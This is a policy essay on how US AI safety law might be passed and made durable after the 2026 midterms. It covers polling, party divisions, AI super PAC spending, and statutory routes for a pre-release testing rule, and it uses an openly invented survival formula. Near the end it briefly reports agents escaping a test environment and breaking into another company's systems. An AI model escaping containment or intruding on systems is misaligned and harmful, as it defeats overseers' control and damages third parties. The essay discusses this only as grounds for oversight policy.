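Polls gave very different estimates of how much AI mattered in the November 2026 midterm elections. In NBC's exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, according to Gage. But Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) cites an October NBC poll in which only 3% named AI data centres as the country's most important issue. Mills's *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (2026) reports that Republican pollster Brent Buchanan ranked AI last among the things that drove votes, at 1%.

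These numbers are compatible because a person can call several issues major but name only one as the most important. Voters can also want action on something that did not decide their vote. When Buchanan's firm asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, respondents put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies.

The larger problem for a safety law is that much of this evidence is about data centres. Seven in ten Americans told Gallup in May that they would oppose an AI data centre in their own community, according to Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026). Opponents of data centres won 40 of 41 local ballot measures in November. People can see a data centre and worry about its effect on their power bill. These results don't show that voters want auditors inside AI companies, or that they would notice if the auditors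 left.

High public concern helps more with passing a safety law than with keeping one. Politicians who want to look tough on AI companies can vote for a safety bill at little risk. A few years later, a legislator could quietly raise the threshold that decides which models the law covers, and few of the voters who wanted a crackdown would hear about it. By contrast, the older Americans who defended Social Security in the 1980s each received a monthly payment.

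Accidents could draw public attention, but they don't necessarily strengthen the law in place. When AI systems involved in the 2026 hack linked to OpenAI fell outside California's SB 53, the hack became an argument for a broader law. A hostile legislator could just as easily cite it as proof that SB 53 was useless. A developer can also wait for public attention to fade before asking for changes.

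### How AI policy became partisan

Jacobson and colleagues studied the years before ChatGPT made AI a prominent political issue. They emailed 7,355 state legislators in December 2021, and 129 offices in 44 states answered. They also traced the debates over AI laws that Idaho, Illinois and Colorado passed between 2019 and 2022.

Among legislators, 65% thought it better to start regulating AI now than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties, and 73% thought AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern. The parties disagreed about how to regulate. Formal government regulation was preferred by 67% of Democrats, compared with 38% of Republicans. Republicans were also about 31 percentage points less likely to support giving government more AI staff and expertise.

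The state debates suggest that AI bills become partisan when they raise the issue of race. The sponsors of Idaho's bill first wanted to require proof that the pretrial software was free of bias. After opponents disputed whether racial bias was a problem, the sponsors cut that requirement and asked only for public access to the tools' workings, and the legislature passed the bill unanimously. In Illinois, both parties supported a 2019 law requiring employers to tell applicants when AI would analyse their video interviews. Two years later, a bloc of Republicans voted against an amendment requiring some employers to report applicants' race.

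On this evidence, frontier safety rules should attract support from both parties more easily than discrimination rules. Catastrophic misuse is a new problem that neither party has claimed as its own issue, and a duty to publish a safety framework resembles the transparency rules that Republicans accepted. But a licensing system with a large new regulator would divide the parties over the size of government.

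Jacobson and colleagues also warn that agreement on mild rules can hide a deeper disagreement. Some Republicans may accept a disclosure rule because it implicitly endorses the technology or heads off stricter rules, while some Democrats may accept it as a first step towards stricter rules. Both groups could vote for the same bill in 2027 and then split over a proposal to strengthen it in 2029.

About 2% of legislators replied to the study, Republicans were overrepresented, and the case studies cover only bills that passed. The study period also ended before the large developers organised their lobbying. The mechanisms seem sensible, but the percentages are old and come from a small sample.

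The states have since divided more clearly. *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others* (Denford, Dawson and colleagues, 2026), a Brookings Institution study, examined 385 AI bills that state legislators introduced up to October 2025. It used qualitative comparative analysis, which looks for combinations of conditions that tend to go with an outcome. Many bills appeared in states with a Democratic-leaning electorate and a young population, and in states with high income and a Democratic governor. Few appeared in states with Republican-leaning voters, in poorer states with older populations, or in states with older populations and Republican governors.

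Denford and colleagues conclude that some states lack the money and staff to legislate, while others lack the political will. Their method finds patterns rather than causes, and they count proposed bills on every AI subject, including deepfakes. Their conclusion still fits the states with frontier AI laws, since California, New York and Illinois are all rich and have Democratic governors. Federal preemption would therefore take power mostly from Democratic states, which gives Democrats in Congress a partisan reason to resist it.

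Congress looks less divided on safety than the states do. Newsweek rated every member's record on AI from 1 (sceptic) to 5 (booster) and found the two parties' averages close on safety, regulation, jobs and national security. They were far apart only on data centres, where Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. These ratings of votes and speeches are a rough measure, but they suggest that frontier safety is not yet a partisan issue in Congress.

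### Campaign money in 2026

AI-focused super PACs had spent $72.3 million on the 2026 elections by 6 November, according to Gage, who used the news site Transformer's spending tracker. Groups favouring light regulation spent $27.9 million of this, and groups favouring stricter rules spent $44.4 million. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites another tracker that puts the total at $79 million across 68 seats. On Transformer's figures, the side that wants more regulation spent more, which Pierson's reasoning about concentrated costs would not predict.

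Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, a third camp that Gage calls AI populists, also spent money trying to make support from the AI industry a liability for candidates. Guardrails Alliance draws on AI industry employees and two unions of teachers and professors.

| Race | Who spent | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New York 12th district, Democratic primary | Leading the Future against Alex Bores (over $8.1 million); Public First for Bores (about $15 million) | Bores lost to Micah Lasher |
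| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future for the Republican Darline Graham ($4.8 million) | Graham lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews |
| Montana 1st district | Leading the Future for the Republican Aaron Flint; Guardrails Alliance against him | Flint lost |
| North Carolina 1st district | Leading the Future for the Republican Laurie Buckhout; Guardrails Alliance against her | Buckhout lost |
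| Florida 25th district | Leading the Future for the Democrat Jared Moskowitz; Public First for the Republican Scott Singer | Moskowitz won |
| Colorado 8th district | Public First for the Democrat Manny Rutinel | Rutinel won |
| Texas 35th district | Public First for the Republican Carlos De La Cruz | De La Cruz lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First for the Republican Pete Ricketts | Ricketts won |

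Party explains the results better than AI money does, although safety groups called them a victory. In the general elections above, the Democrat won every race except Nebraska's, where Ricketts beat an independent. Florida is the clearest case, because the Democrat backed by the anti-regulation network beat the Republican backed by the safety network. All 11 candidates the populist groups targeted in the general election lost, but Gage cautions that most were Republicans in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats.

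The New York primary is better evidence, since both candidates were Democrats. Bores, who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act, lost even though Public First spent nearly twice as much for him as Leading the Future spent against him. But Lasher, who won, also campaigned on AI safety, so the nomination still went to a supporter of regulation.

Campaign money can influence even legislators it isn't spent against, because they fear being next. White (2026) makes this argument about the cryptocurrency industry in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms, and why they say they didn’t*. The industry's main network won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. If the AI networks now frighten members of Congress less, a safety law becomes easier to pass. But Leading the Future still has more than $20 million and says it is aiming for 2028, and an industry group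 needs far less money to lobby for a quiet amendment than to win a Senate seat.

### What the new Congress could do

In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, a Transformer analysis, Hashim (2026) argues that AI did not decide most people's votes but the election result will probably decide AI policy. Hashim expects Congress to pass a bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act in the first few months of 2027, with mandatory testing, approval for the most powerful models and narrower preemption. Hashim reasons that members will fear the industry's money less and that companies preparing for a possible Democratic president in 2029 will soften their opposition.

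WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a law firm's advice to companies, also expects AI to top the agenda but puts more weight on investigations. It predicts subpoenas and hearings on chip exports, how developers test their models, and the capacity and independence of CAISI. It advises companies to assess their exposure in states with new attorneys general and to make sure their voluntary commitments match what they tell Congress and regulators. The firm evidently thinks a broken commitment could bring legal trouble even without a new statute.

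Hashim's forecast seems a little too confident. By WilmerHale's count, Democrats won 55 Senate seats and 256 House seats, so they would need five Republican senators to end debate on a bill. Overriding a veto by President Trump would take 12 Republican senators and 34 House Republicans if every member voted. Trump might sign a strong bill, as Hashim suggests, but in November he told foreign leaders that he opposed robust regulation.

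Timing may matter as much as vote counts. Leicht, in *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, thinks the best chance for AI legislation comes right after the midterms and ends with the primaries. But a hurried law could cause problems later. Hashim notes that large majorities reduce Democrats' need to compromise, but Ragusa and Birkhead found that laws passed with one party's votes are more likely to face repeal. Because a 2027 law would need Trump's signature and some Republican senators' votes, it may be weaker than safety groups want but more likely to last.

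### Jobs, power bills and children

Few candidates campaigned on model testing. They talked about jobs, electricity prices and children's use of chatbots. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) quotes a Semafor report that Democrats in more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races ran advertisements against technology companies or data centres. This anger could help a safety law pass. Andrew Mamo, who advised several Democratic campaigns, told the Newsweek webinar that Mills reported on that voters were not angry about one specific thing but felt the world was "less and less in their control". A law that lets the government check powerful models addresses that complaint, and a legislator who wants to respond to several worries at once might well include it.

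But other measures address the complaint more visibly. Voters can see a moratorium on data centres by the next election, and a ban on certain chatbots for children is simple enough for parents to explain to each other. Committees have limited time, and companies might gladly accept a chatbot rule to avoid an audit. Moratoria could slow AI development by limiting computing power, but they would not require developers to test their models.

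Tying safety to data centres could also draw it into the one AI dispute that clearly divides the parties in Congress. Voters are less divided, as CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most self-identified Republicans also opposed a new data centre in their area, though they mostly voted for Republican candidates.

Putting everything in one bill would give unions and parents' groups a reason to defend the safety provisions, because a repeal would threaten their own gains. Like Colorado's first AI law, it would also draw opposition from the employers, schools and app makers that a narrow frontier law leaves alone. Separate bills passed at about the same time seem safer. Public anger about AI would help each of them through Congress, and a backlash against the rules on hiring software would not automatically spread to the rules on frontier models.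 But the frontier bill would still lack a large group of ordinary people who see it as theirs.

### How the route changes who turns up

When an agency uses an old statute, most of these groups never get involved. Opponents of Lutnick's June letter had no bill to lobby against, so Anthropic negotiated and a single customer sued. Notice-and-comment rulemaking involves more people, but mainly those whose lawyers read the Federal Register. Both opposition and support are therefore weak at the start. Almost nobody outside the industry had a reason to protest when Commerce abandoned its reporting rule for AI developers.

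Amending an old statute attracts the groups that already care about it. Jacobson and colleagues use the term "subsystem shopping" for doing this deliberately, when advocates place a new issue in whichever existing policy area has the most favorable politics. Colorado's facial recognition bill combined schools with policing, which helped it avoid the usual party fight over crime. For frontier AI, amending the export-control act would bring in members of both parties who want to restrict China, along with Nvidia and other chip companies that want to sell there. Amending the FTC Act would bring in a much wider range of businesses and their existing disputes with the commission.

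A new federal statute would involve nearly everyone, particularly if it preempts state law. Governors and state attorneys general have little reason to fight over an export licence, but they will fight to keep their own powers. Campaign networks on both sides also raised their money with a national law in mind. A new statute is the hardest option to pass, but it is the only one likely to create organised supporters who know what the law contains. An export-control amendment may need such supporters less, since members of Congress who worry about China would probably defend it anyway.

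## One safety rule compared across the three routes

The routes are easier to compare if the rule stays the same. Suppose CAISI must test every frontier model for dangerous capabilities before release, and the Commerce Secretary can delay release for up to 60 days if the results are bad.

Several influential people want a similar rule. In June 2026 Anthropic published a framework that would require independent testing and let the government block or delay a release, according to Quartz (2026). The framework would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, from companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wanted President Trump's executive order to make such tests mandatory. Senator Klobuchar has said that any deal must make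 developers work with government experts to test their models, as Stan reported.

### Under existing statutes

No agency has clear power to require the test. Commerce could demand a developer's own results under a section of the Defense Production Act, as long as Congress keeps it in force. It could also ask the developer to let CAISI run the test voluntarily, and send an export letter if the developer refuses. The delay would then depend on the same reading of export law as the June order to Anthropic.

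The first lawsuit would challenge the government's authority to impose the delay. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that an agency would need new legislation to require government approval of AI models before release, largely because of the major questions doctrine. The government's best hope would be to lift the delay before a judge ruled.

A new president could end the arrangement on the first day by revoking the order and telling Commerce to send no more letters. Or the president could keep it and use it more harshly, since no statute would define a bad result.

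### Through an amendment

Two amendments together would come closer to the rule. Congress could write CAISI into statute and add remote access to the export-control act, as the House has voted to do. One more sentence in that act could exempt any model that CAISI had tested from the new licence requirement. Frontier developers sell abroad, so most would probably take the test. Developers could still skip it for models released only to Americans or models whose weights they published.

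A developer could no longer easily argue that Commerce lacked the power. The export-control act exempts most decisions from ordinary judicial review, so the developer's lawyers would probably make constitutional arguments instead.

A new Secretary could withdraw the finding that remote use poses a serious risk, and the licence requirement would then cover nothing. CAISI could still test models that developers submit voluntarily. A later Secretary could restore the finding without a vote in Congress.

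### Through a new statute

Only a new statute could contain the whole rule, including the duty to submit a model, the standard for a delay and the right to appeal. If Congress expressly delegated these decisions, a challenge to the Secretary's authority would probably fail quickly. The Senate draft comes closest to such a statute, since it includes a power to block releases and provides for appeals to federal court.

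The rule's effect would depend on details such as deadlines and definitions. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposal under which CAISI would have to test every model but could not block any, and a developer could release its model if CAISI missed the deadline. If CAISI had too few staff to meet its deadlines, models could be released without completed tests. The institute also warns about undefined terms. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and four years later officials still had not settled which incidents companies must report.

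The first lawsuit would invoke free speech, as it probably would after an amendment. Courts are very suspicious of prior restraints, which are government bans on speech before it occurs. Mark and Scher expect judges to treat release approval as an administrative restraint, a licensing scheme with procedural safeguards, and probably to uphold it. A classic restraint, such as an order classifying AI research, would survive only if the government showed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat.

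Mark and Scher also think the First Amendment likely protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. They rely partly on *Bernstein*, a 1990s encryption case in which the appeals court would not treat object code as speech. The Supreme Court never heard the case, so the question is still open. In 1965 the Court struck down Maryland's film-licensing law because it set no short deadline for the censor and gave no quick access to a judge. The 60-day limit and a fast appeal would therefore help the rule in court.

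Only Congress could repeal the statute, but a later administration hostile to it might be able to undermine it without repeal. If the statute let untested models go ahead after a deadline, the president could cut CAISI's staff so that it couldn't finish the tests in time.

Passing the statute is the hardest part. Cruz cancelled a committee session on AI before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety. At the end of September, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bill before the election.

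### A rough calculation

A simple formula can combine these considerations:

Value = p × s × [1 − (1 − h)^(T − d)] / h

The chance that the government adopts the rule is p, and the share of the full aim it achieves is s. The yearly chance of losing the rule is h, the delay before it starts is d, and the number of years that matter is T. The fraction adds up the chance that the rule is still in force in each year. With a yearly loss of 0.25 and no delay, three years give 1 + 0.75 + 0.5625, or about 2.3. Multiplying by p and s gives the expected number of years of full protection.

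All the inputs below are invented. They are meant to be roughly consistent with the evidence on each route, but nobody has measured them.

| Route | p | s | h | d | Value over ten years | Value over three years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agency action | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0 | 1.21 | 0.74 |
| Amendment | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.05 | 1 | 1.77 | 0.47 |
| New statute | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.08 | 2 | 1.22 | 0.20 |

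A 0.25 chance of being lost each year gives agency action about a one in three chance of lasting through a four-year presidential term. The amendment's yearly chance of 0.05 is near the rate at which Congress restructured or ended federal programmes. The new statute's figure is slightly higher because it would have more opponents.

The amendment comes out well ahead over ten years. Over three years agency action comes out ahead, although it is the weakest and most fragile version of the rule. The amendment overtakes agency action in the sixth year, and the statute does so only in the tenth. Some disagreements about legal routes are therefore disagreements about how soon the danger will arrive. Someone who expects dangerous models by 2029 should want officials to use the powers they have now, while someone worried mainly about the 2030s has good reason to put the effort into Congress.

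The November election probably changed the statute's chance of adoption more than any other input. If that chance rises from 0.2 to 0.3, the statute's ten-year value rises to 1.83 and narrowly exceeds the amendment's. At 0.5 it reaches 3.0, far above the other two routes. But better odds in Congress help little if the danger comes early, because the statute takes two years to start. Over three years, even a 0.5 chance gives the statute a value of only 0.5, less than that of agency action.

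The formula counts every year equally, though one very dangerous release in an unprotected year could cause most of the harm. It treats the loss of a rule as total and permanent, but real rules often weaken gradually and sometimes return. It also assumes that a rule can only help, so it leaves out safe models held back by mistake and officials who use a delay to punish a critic.

The inputs also affect each other. Sponsors who want a bill to pass usually accept a weaker one, which raises p and lowers s, as happened with California's and New York's frontier laws. The table also compares the routes as if a government had to choose one, but it could use agency action for the first two years and a statute after that. Agency action scores 0.56 in those two years, while the statute scores zero.

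### Whether a weak first step leads to a stronger one

If a government uses several routes, an early rule can make a later one easier or harder to pass. Researchers have studied this most in climate policy. *Sequencing to Ratchet Up Climate Policy Stringency* (Pahle, Burtraw and colleagues, 2018) uses Germany and California to develop a model in which early policies remove barriers that keep later ones weak. German subsidies for wind and solar power, for example, created an industry with a stake in further climate policy and helped make clean power cheaper.

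*Step-by-Step* (2024), a post on the law blog Legal Planet, argues that a new policy has no strong groups behind it at first but threatens powerful existing ones, so the first steps should mostly aim to create or convert supporters. By that standard, a reporting duty is a poor first step, and mandatory testing by outside firms is a better one.

*Starting low, reaching high?*, by Leipprand, Flachsland and Pahle, finds that tools to control costs, compensation for reluctant parties and learning from experience may help EU climate and energy rules tighten. *Policy sequencing towards carbon pricing among the world's largest emitters*, by Linsenmeier, Mohommad and Schwerhoff (2022), finds consistent sequences of policies leading towards carbon pricing across the G20 economies and 18 other large emitters. These patterns don't prove that the early policies caused the later ones, because governments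 may do the easy things first. Climate policy has also taken decades to tighten, and regulators may not have that much time with AI.

A weak policy can also replace a strong one. In one survey experiment, 70% of respondents supported a carbon tax when it was the only policy offered, but only 55% did when they could also choose a scheme that signed households up for green electricity by default. Graduates of a public policy school, many of whom had held jobs that influenced policy, reacted the same way. But a default scheme for retirement saving did not reduce support for the carbon tax, and telling people how little the electricity scheme would achieve restored most or all of the lost support.

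Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2017), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, found a similar effect when companies act voluntarily. Fairly modest environmental programmes made voters, activists and officials less likely to seek strict regulation, but only when nearly every company in the industry had joined. *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, which presents an economic model, similarly finds that self-regulation delays public rules, though it saves administrative costs.

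The White House accord on auditors comes close to meeting that condition, because it includes most of the leading American developers. So far it doesn't seem to have satisfied many people. Members of Congress and California officials have proposed much stricter rules since the companies signed it. The summer's AI hacks probably made voluntary promises look inadequate, and without them the accord might have reduced demand for legislation more.

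With these invented numbers, if agency action destroyed every chance of a new statute, the government would gain 1.21 and lose 1.22 over ten years, roughly breaking even. Over three years it would come out well ahead. If agency action also prevented the amendment, the government would be clearly worse off over ten years. If agency action instead raised the statute's chance from 0.2 to 0.3, that effect alone would add 0.61, about half of what agency action is worth by itself.

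### When a weak rule makes products less safe

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) describes another, non-political way for a weak rule to fail. In its model, a developer builds a general-purpose AI system and a specialist company adapts it, perhaps for medical screening. Each can pay to make the product safer, and they share the revenue. A regulator sets a minimum level of safety for one or both of them.

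A small example shows how this can backfire. Suppose the finished product earns 4 for each unit of safety, the two companies split the revenue equally, and each pays a cost equal to the square of the safety it adds. Without any rule, each company adds 1 unit, so the product has 2 units of safety and each company earns a profit of 3.

Now the regulator requires only the specialist to deliver a safety level of at least 1.8. The developer can stop spending on safety, because the specialist must reach 1.8 anyway. The developer's profit rises to 3.6, the specialist's falls to 0.36, and the product is less safe than it was without the rule. If the regulator instead requires 1.1 from the developer and 2.2 in the finished product, both companies earn about 3.2 and the product is safer than before. Setting minimums for both works because each company can rely on the other to do its part.

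Agencies applying old statutes are the most likely to fall into this trap, since those statutes mostly govern uses such as lending or medical care. A duty to test models before release avoids it by regulating the developer first. But the economic model should carry less weight for catastrophic risks, because it assumes that customers pay more for a safer product. That is plausible for medical software, but few customers would pay extra for a chatbot that refuses to help strangers make a biological weapon.

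### Features that help a rule survive

Halving the yearly chance of loss would raise the ten-year value of agency action from 1.21 to 1.89, which is higher than the amendment's value. It would raise the new statute's value only from 1.22 to 1.39. Protection against loss therefore adds the most value to agency action, but it is also hardest to get on that route because most of the features below need legislation.

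Rules also differ in how badly they fail. Asterisk's *AI policy must fail gracefully* uses the engineering idea of graceful degradation, in which a system keeps working in a reduced form when a part breaks, as when an airliner lands after losing an engine. For AI laws, the most likely failure is that the executive branch does not cooperate.

Fees paid by developers could keep CAISI's testers employed through a budget dispute, but would not protect them from their own leaders. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, for example, gets its money from the Federal Reserve instead of the yearly budget. In February 2025 its acting director declined to request any money, and that July Congress cut the maximum it could request by nearly half.

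Congress can also let several authorities enforce the same duty, so that one hostile agency cannot make it meaningless. State attorneys general are the obvious candidates, but most lack technical staff. Asterisk suggests a federally funded network of experts at the FTC to help them, and concedes that this would probably need a Democratic president and at least one Democratic chamber. The Supreme Court's *Slaughter* decision has since weakened the idea, because a president can now replace the FTC's majority at will. Shared enforcement would also suit only part of the testing rule. It would be safe to let all fifty states sue over a skipped test, but letting each one delay a release would make abuse much more likely.

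Employees can expose violations that officials would rather ignore. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan bill from Senator Chuck Grassley, would protect employees who report serious AI dangers, even where no law forbids the conduct. An employee who suffered retaliation would complain to the Labor Department, and could go to federal court if the department made no final decision within 180 days. A hostile department could still hastily reject the complaint before the deadline, as Asterisk notes, but it would have to take a position on the record. California's SB 53 protects only certain employees responsible for managing catastrophic risks, so the federal bill would cover many more people.

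### Expiry dates and triggers

Dickinson and Frazier favor sunset clauses because supporters must show that a rule works before legislators renew it. They also want each statute to specify in advance who will review it, by what measures, and which findings would lead to repeal. They admit that a badly designed review becomes a formality.

In the rough calculation, the amendment's ten-year value would fall by about a fifth, from 1.77 to 1.43, if it expired after five years with an even chance of renewal. An expiry date could still be worthwhile for the power to delay a release, which a hostile administration could misuse. It makes little sense for CAISI, since a testing office loses staff and skills when its future is uncertain. Congress could set separate expiry terms for the two parts of the rule, so that a deadlock would end the delays but leave the tests.

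A trigger clause works in the other direction, starting a duty when a specified event occurs. Skladany's *Adaptive AI Laws* proposes that legislators pass rules now that tighten automatically as models become more powerful, which would give developers notice and save Congress from acting in a hurry. LawAI (2026) published sample text for a trigger that would start a rule once the Commerce Secretary found that AI could cheaply and reliably automate compliance with it. This is meant to offer both sides a trade, with no regulation yet but a firm commitment to regulate later.

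As LawAI acknowledges, nothing in the sample text forces the Secretary to make the finding, so a deregulatory administration could delay the rule for years. A better clause would start the duty on a fixed date unless the Secretary published reasons for waiting. For the testing rule, Congress could make the delay power available as soon as any CAISI test found that a model gave substantial help with a biological weapon. Officials would still have some discretion because they choose the tests, but a test finding is harder to postpone quietly than a general judgement about the state of AI.

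### Protection against misuse

Some features that make a legal power last also keep it available to people who would abuse it. In July 2026 Representative Ted Lieu introduced a bipartisan bill that would require a shutdown mechanism in AI systems and let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to use it in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). This power might stop a model that was attacking hospitals, but a president could also try to use it against a company that had criticised the government.

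The testing rule would be safer if every developer above the same threshold took the same published tests, and if the Secretary had to give written reasons for a delay and defend them quickly in court. The government might reasonably keep some test questions secret, but it has much less reason to hide the standard for passing.

It is harder to decide what should happen when CAISI fails to finish a test. If the release goes ahead anyway, a hostile administration can defeat the rule by leaving tests unfinished, but if the release has to wait, the same inaction can block a company. A workable compromise might be to hold the model until day 60 and then allow its release unless a judge extends the delay. This would give developers the benefit of the doubt, and an understaffed CAISI would still miss dangerous models, but officials could not block a release indefinitely without justifying the delay.

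Asterisk acknowledges that spreading authority also slows down a well-intentioned administration. Delay does more harm when a danger moves fast, so it seems sensible to let one official act first for a short time and bring in judges and other enforcers immediately afterwards.

### Preparing without regulating yet

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, offer a way to avoid some of these choices. They assume that AI might cause a change as large as the industrial revolution within ten years, though nobody knows what its dangers will be. Governments will eventually have to oversee such a technology, and building the ability to do so takes years. They therefore want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now and spend almost without limit on preparing to oversee AI.

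Much of their programme concerns information and staff. Developers would report to the government and submit to audits, Congress would write CAISI into law and fund it, and officials would hire more experts than they currently need. Agencies would define which models the rules cover, which would avoid the problem with SB 1047's $100 million cost threshold. A few months after that bill passed, DeepSeek released R1, and the final training run for its base version had apparently cost less than $6 million.

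By one estimate, the abandoned reporting rule under the Defense Production Act would have required about five companies to send an email every few months. The companies asked for changes but did not object to the basic idea. This weakens the common claim that safety rules must slow innovation, although it is much weaker evidence about rules that impose delays than about reporting rules.

One objection is that officials who receive new powers will look for reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock reply that the powers to collect information and run tests are hard to abuse. They left out wider emergency powers, partly because of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. They say the government might want the power to cut a company out of defence supply chains in a real emergency, but appeared to be abusing it in that dispute.

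Dickinson and Frazier would leave most AI harms to the courts and think that doing nothing may often be best. Winter and Bullock have the better argument about preparation, because a government cannot recruit and train a testing staff in the week after a disaster, while a court can wait for a case. Waiting is also not neutral if Congress has meanwhile barred the states from acting.

Winter and Bullock's programme supports only half of the testing rule. CAISI would learn that a model was dangerous, but the Secretary would have no new power to delay it and might fall back on an export letter. That gap was easier to accept in April, when they published the essay. By late August, according to LawAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute had all disclosed serious failures to contain AI agents. In one, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of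 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Mackenzie Arnold, LawAI's head of US policy, responded by calling for mandatory incident reports and clearly defined government powers to respond "before the next major incident". Winter and Bullock had already written that preparation might stop being enough once serious risks appeared.
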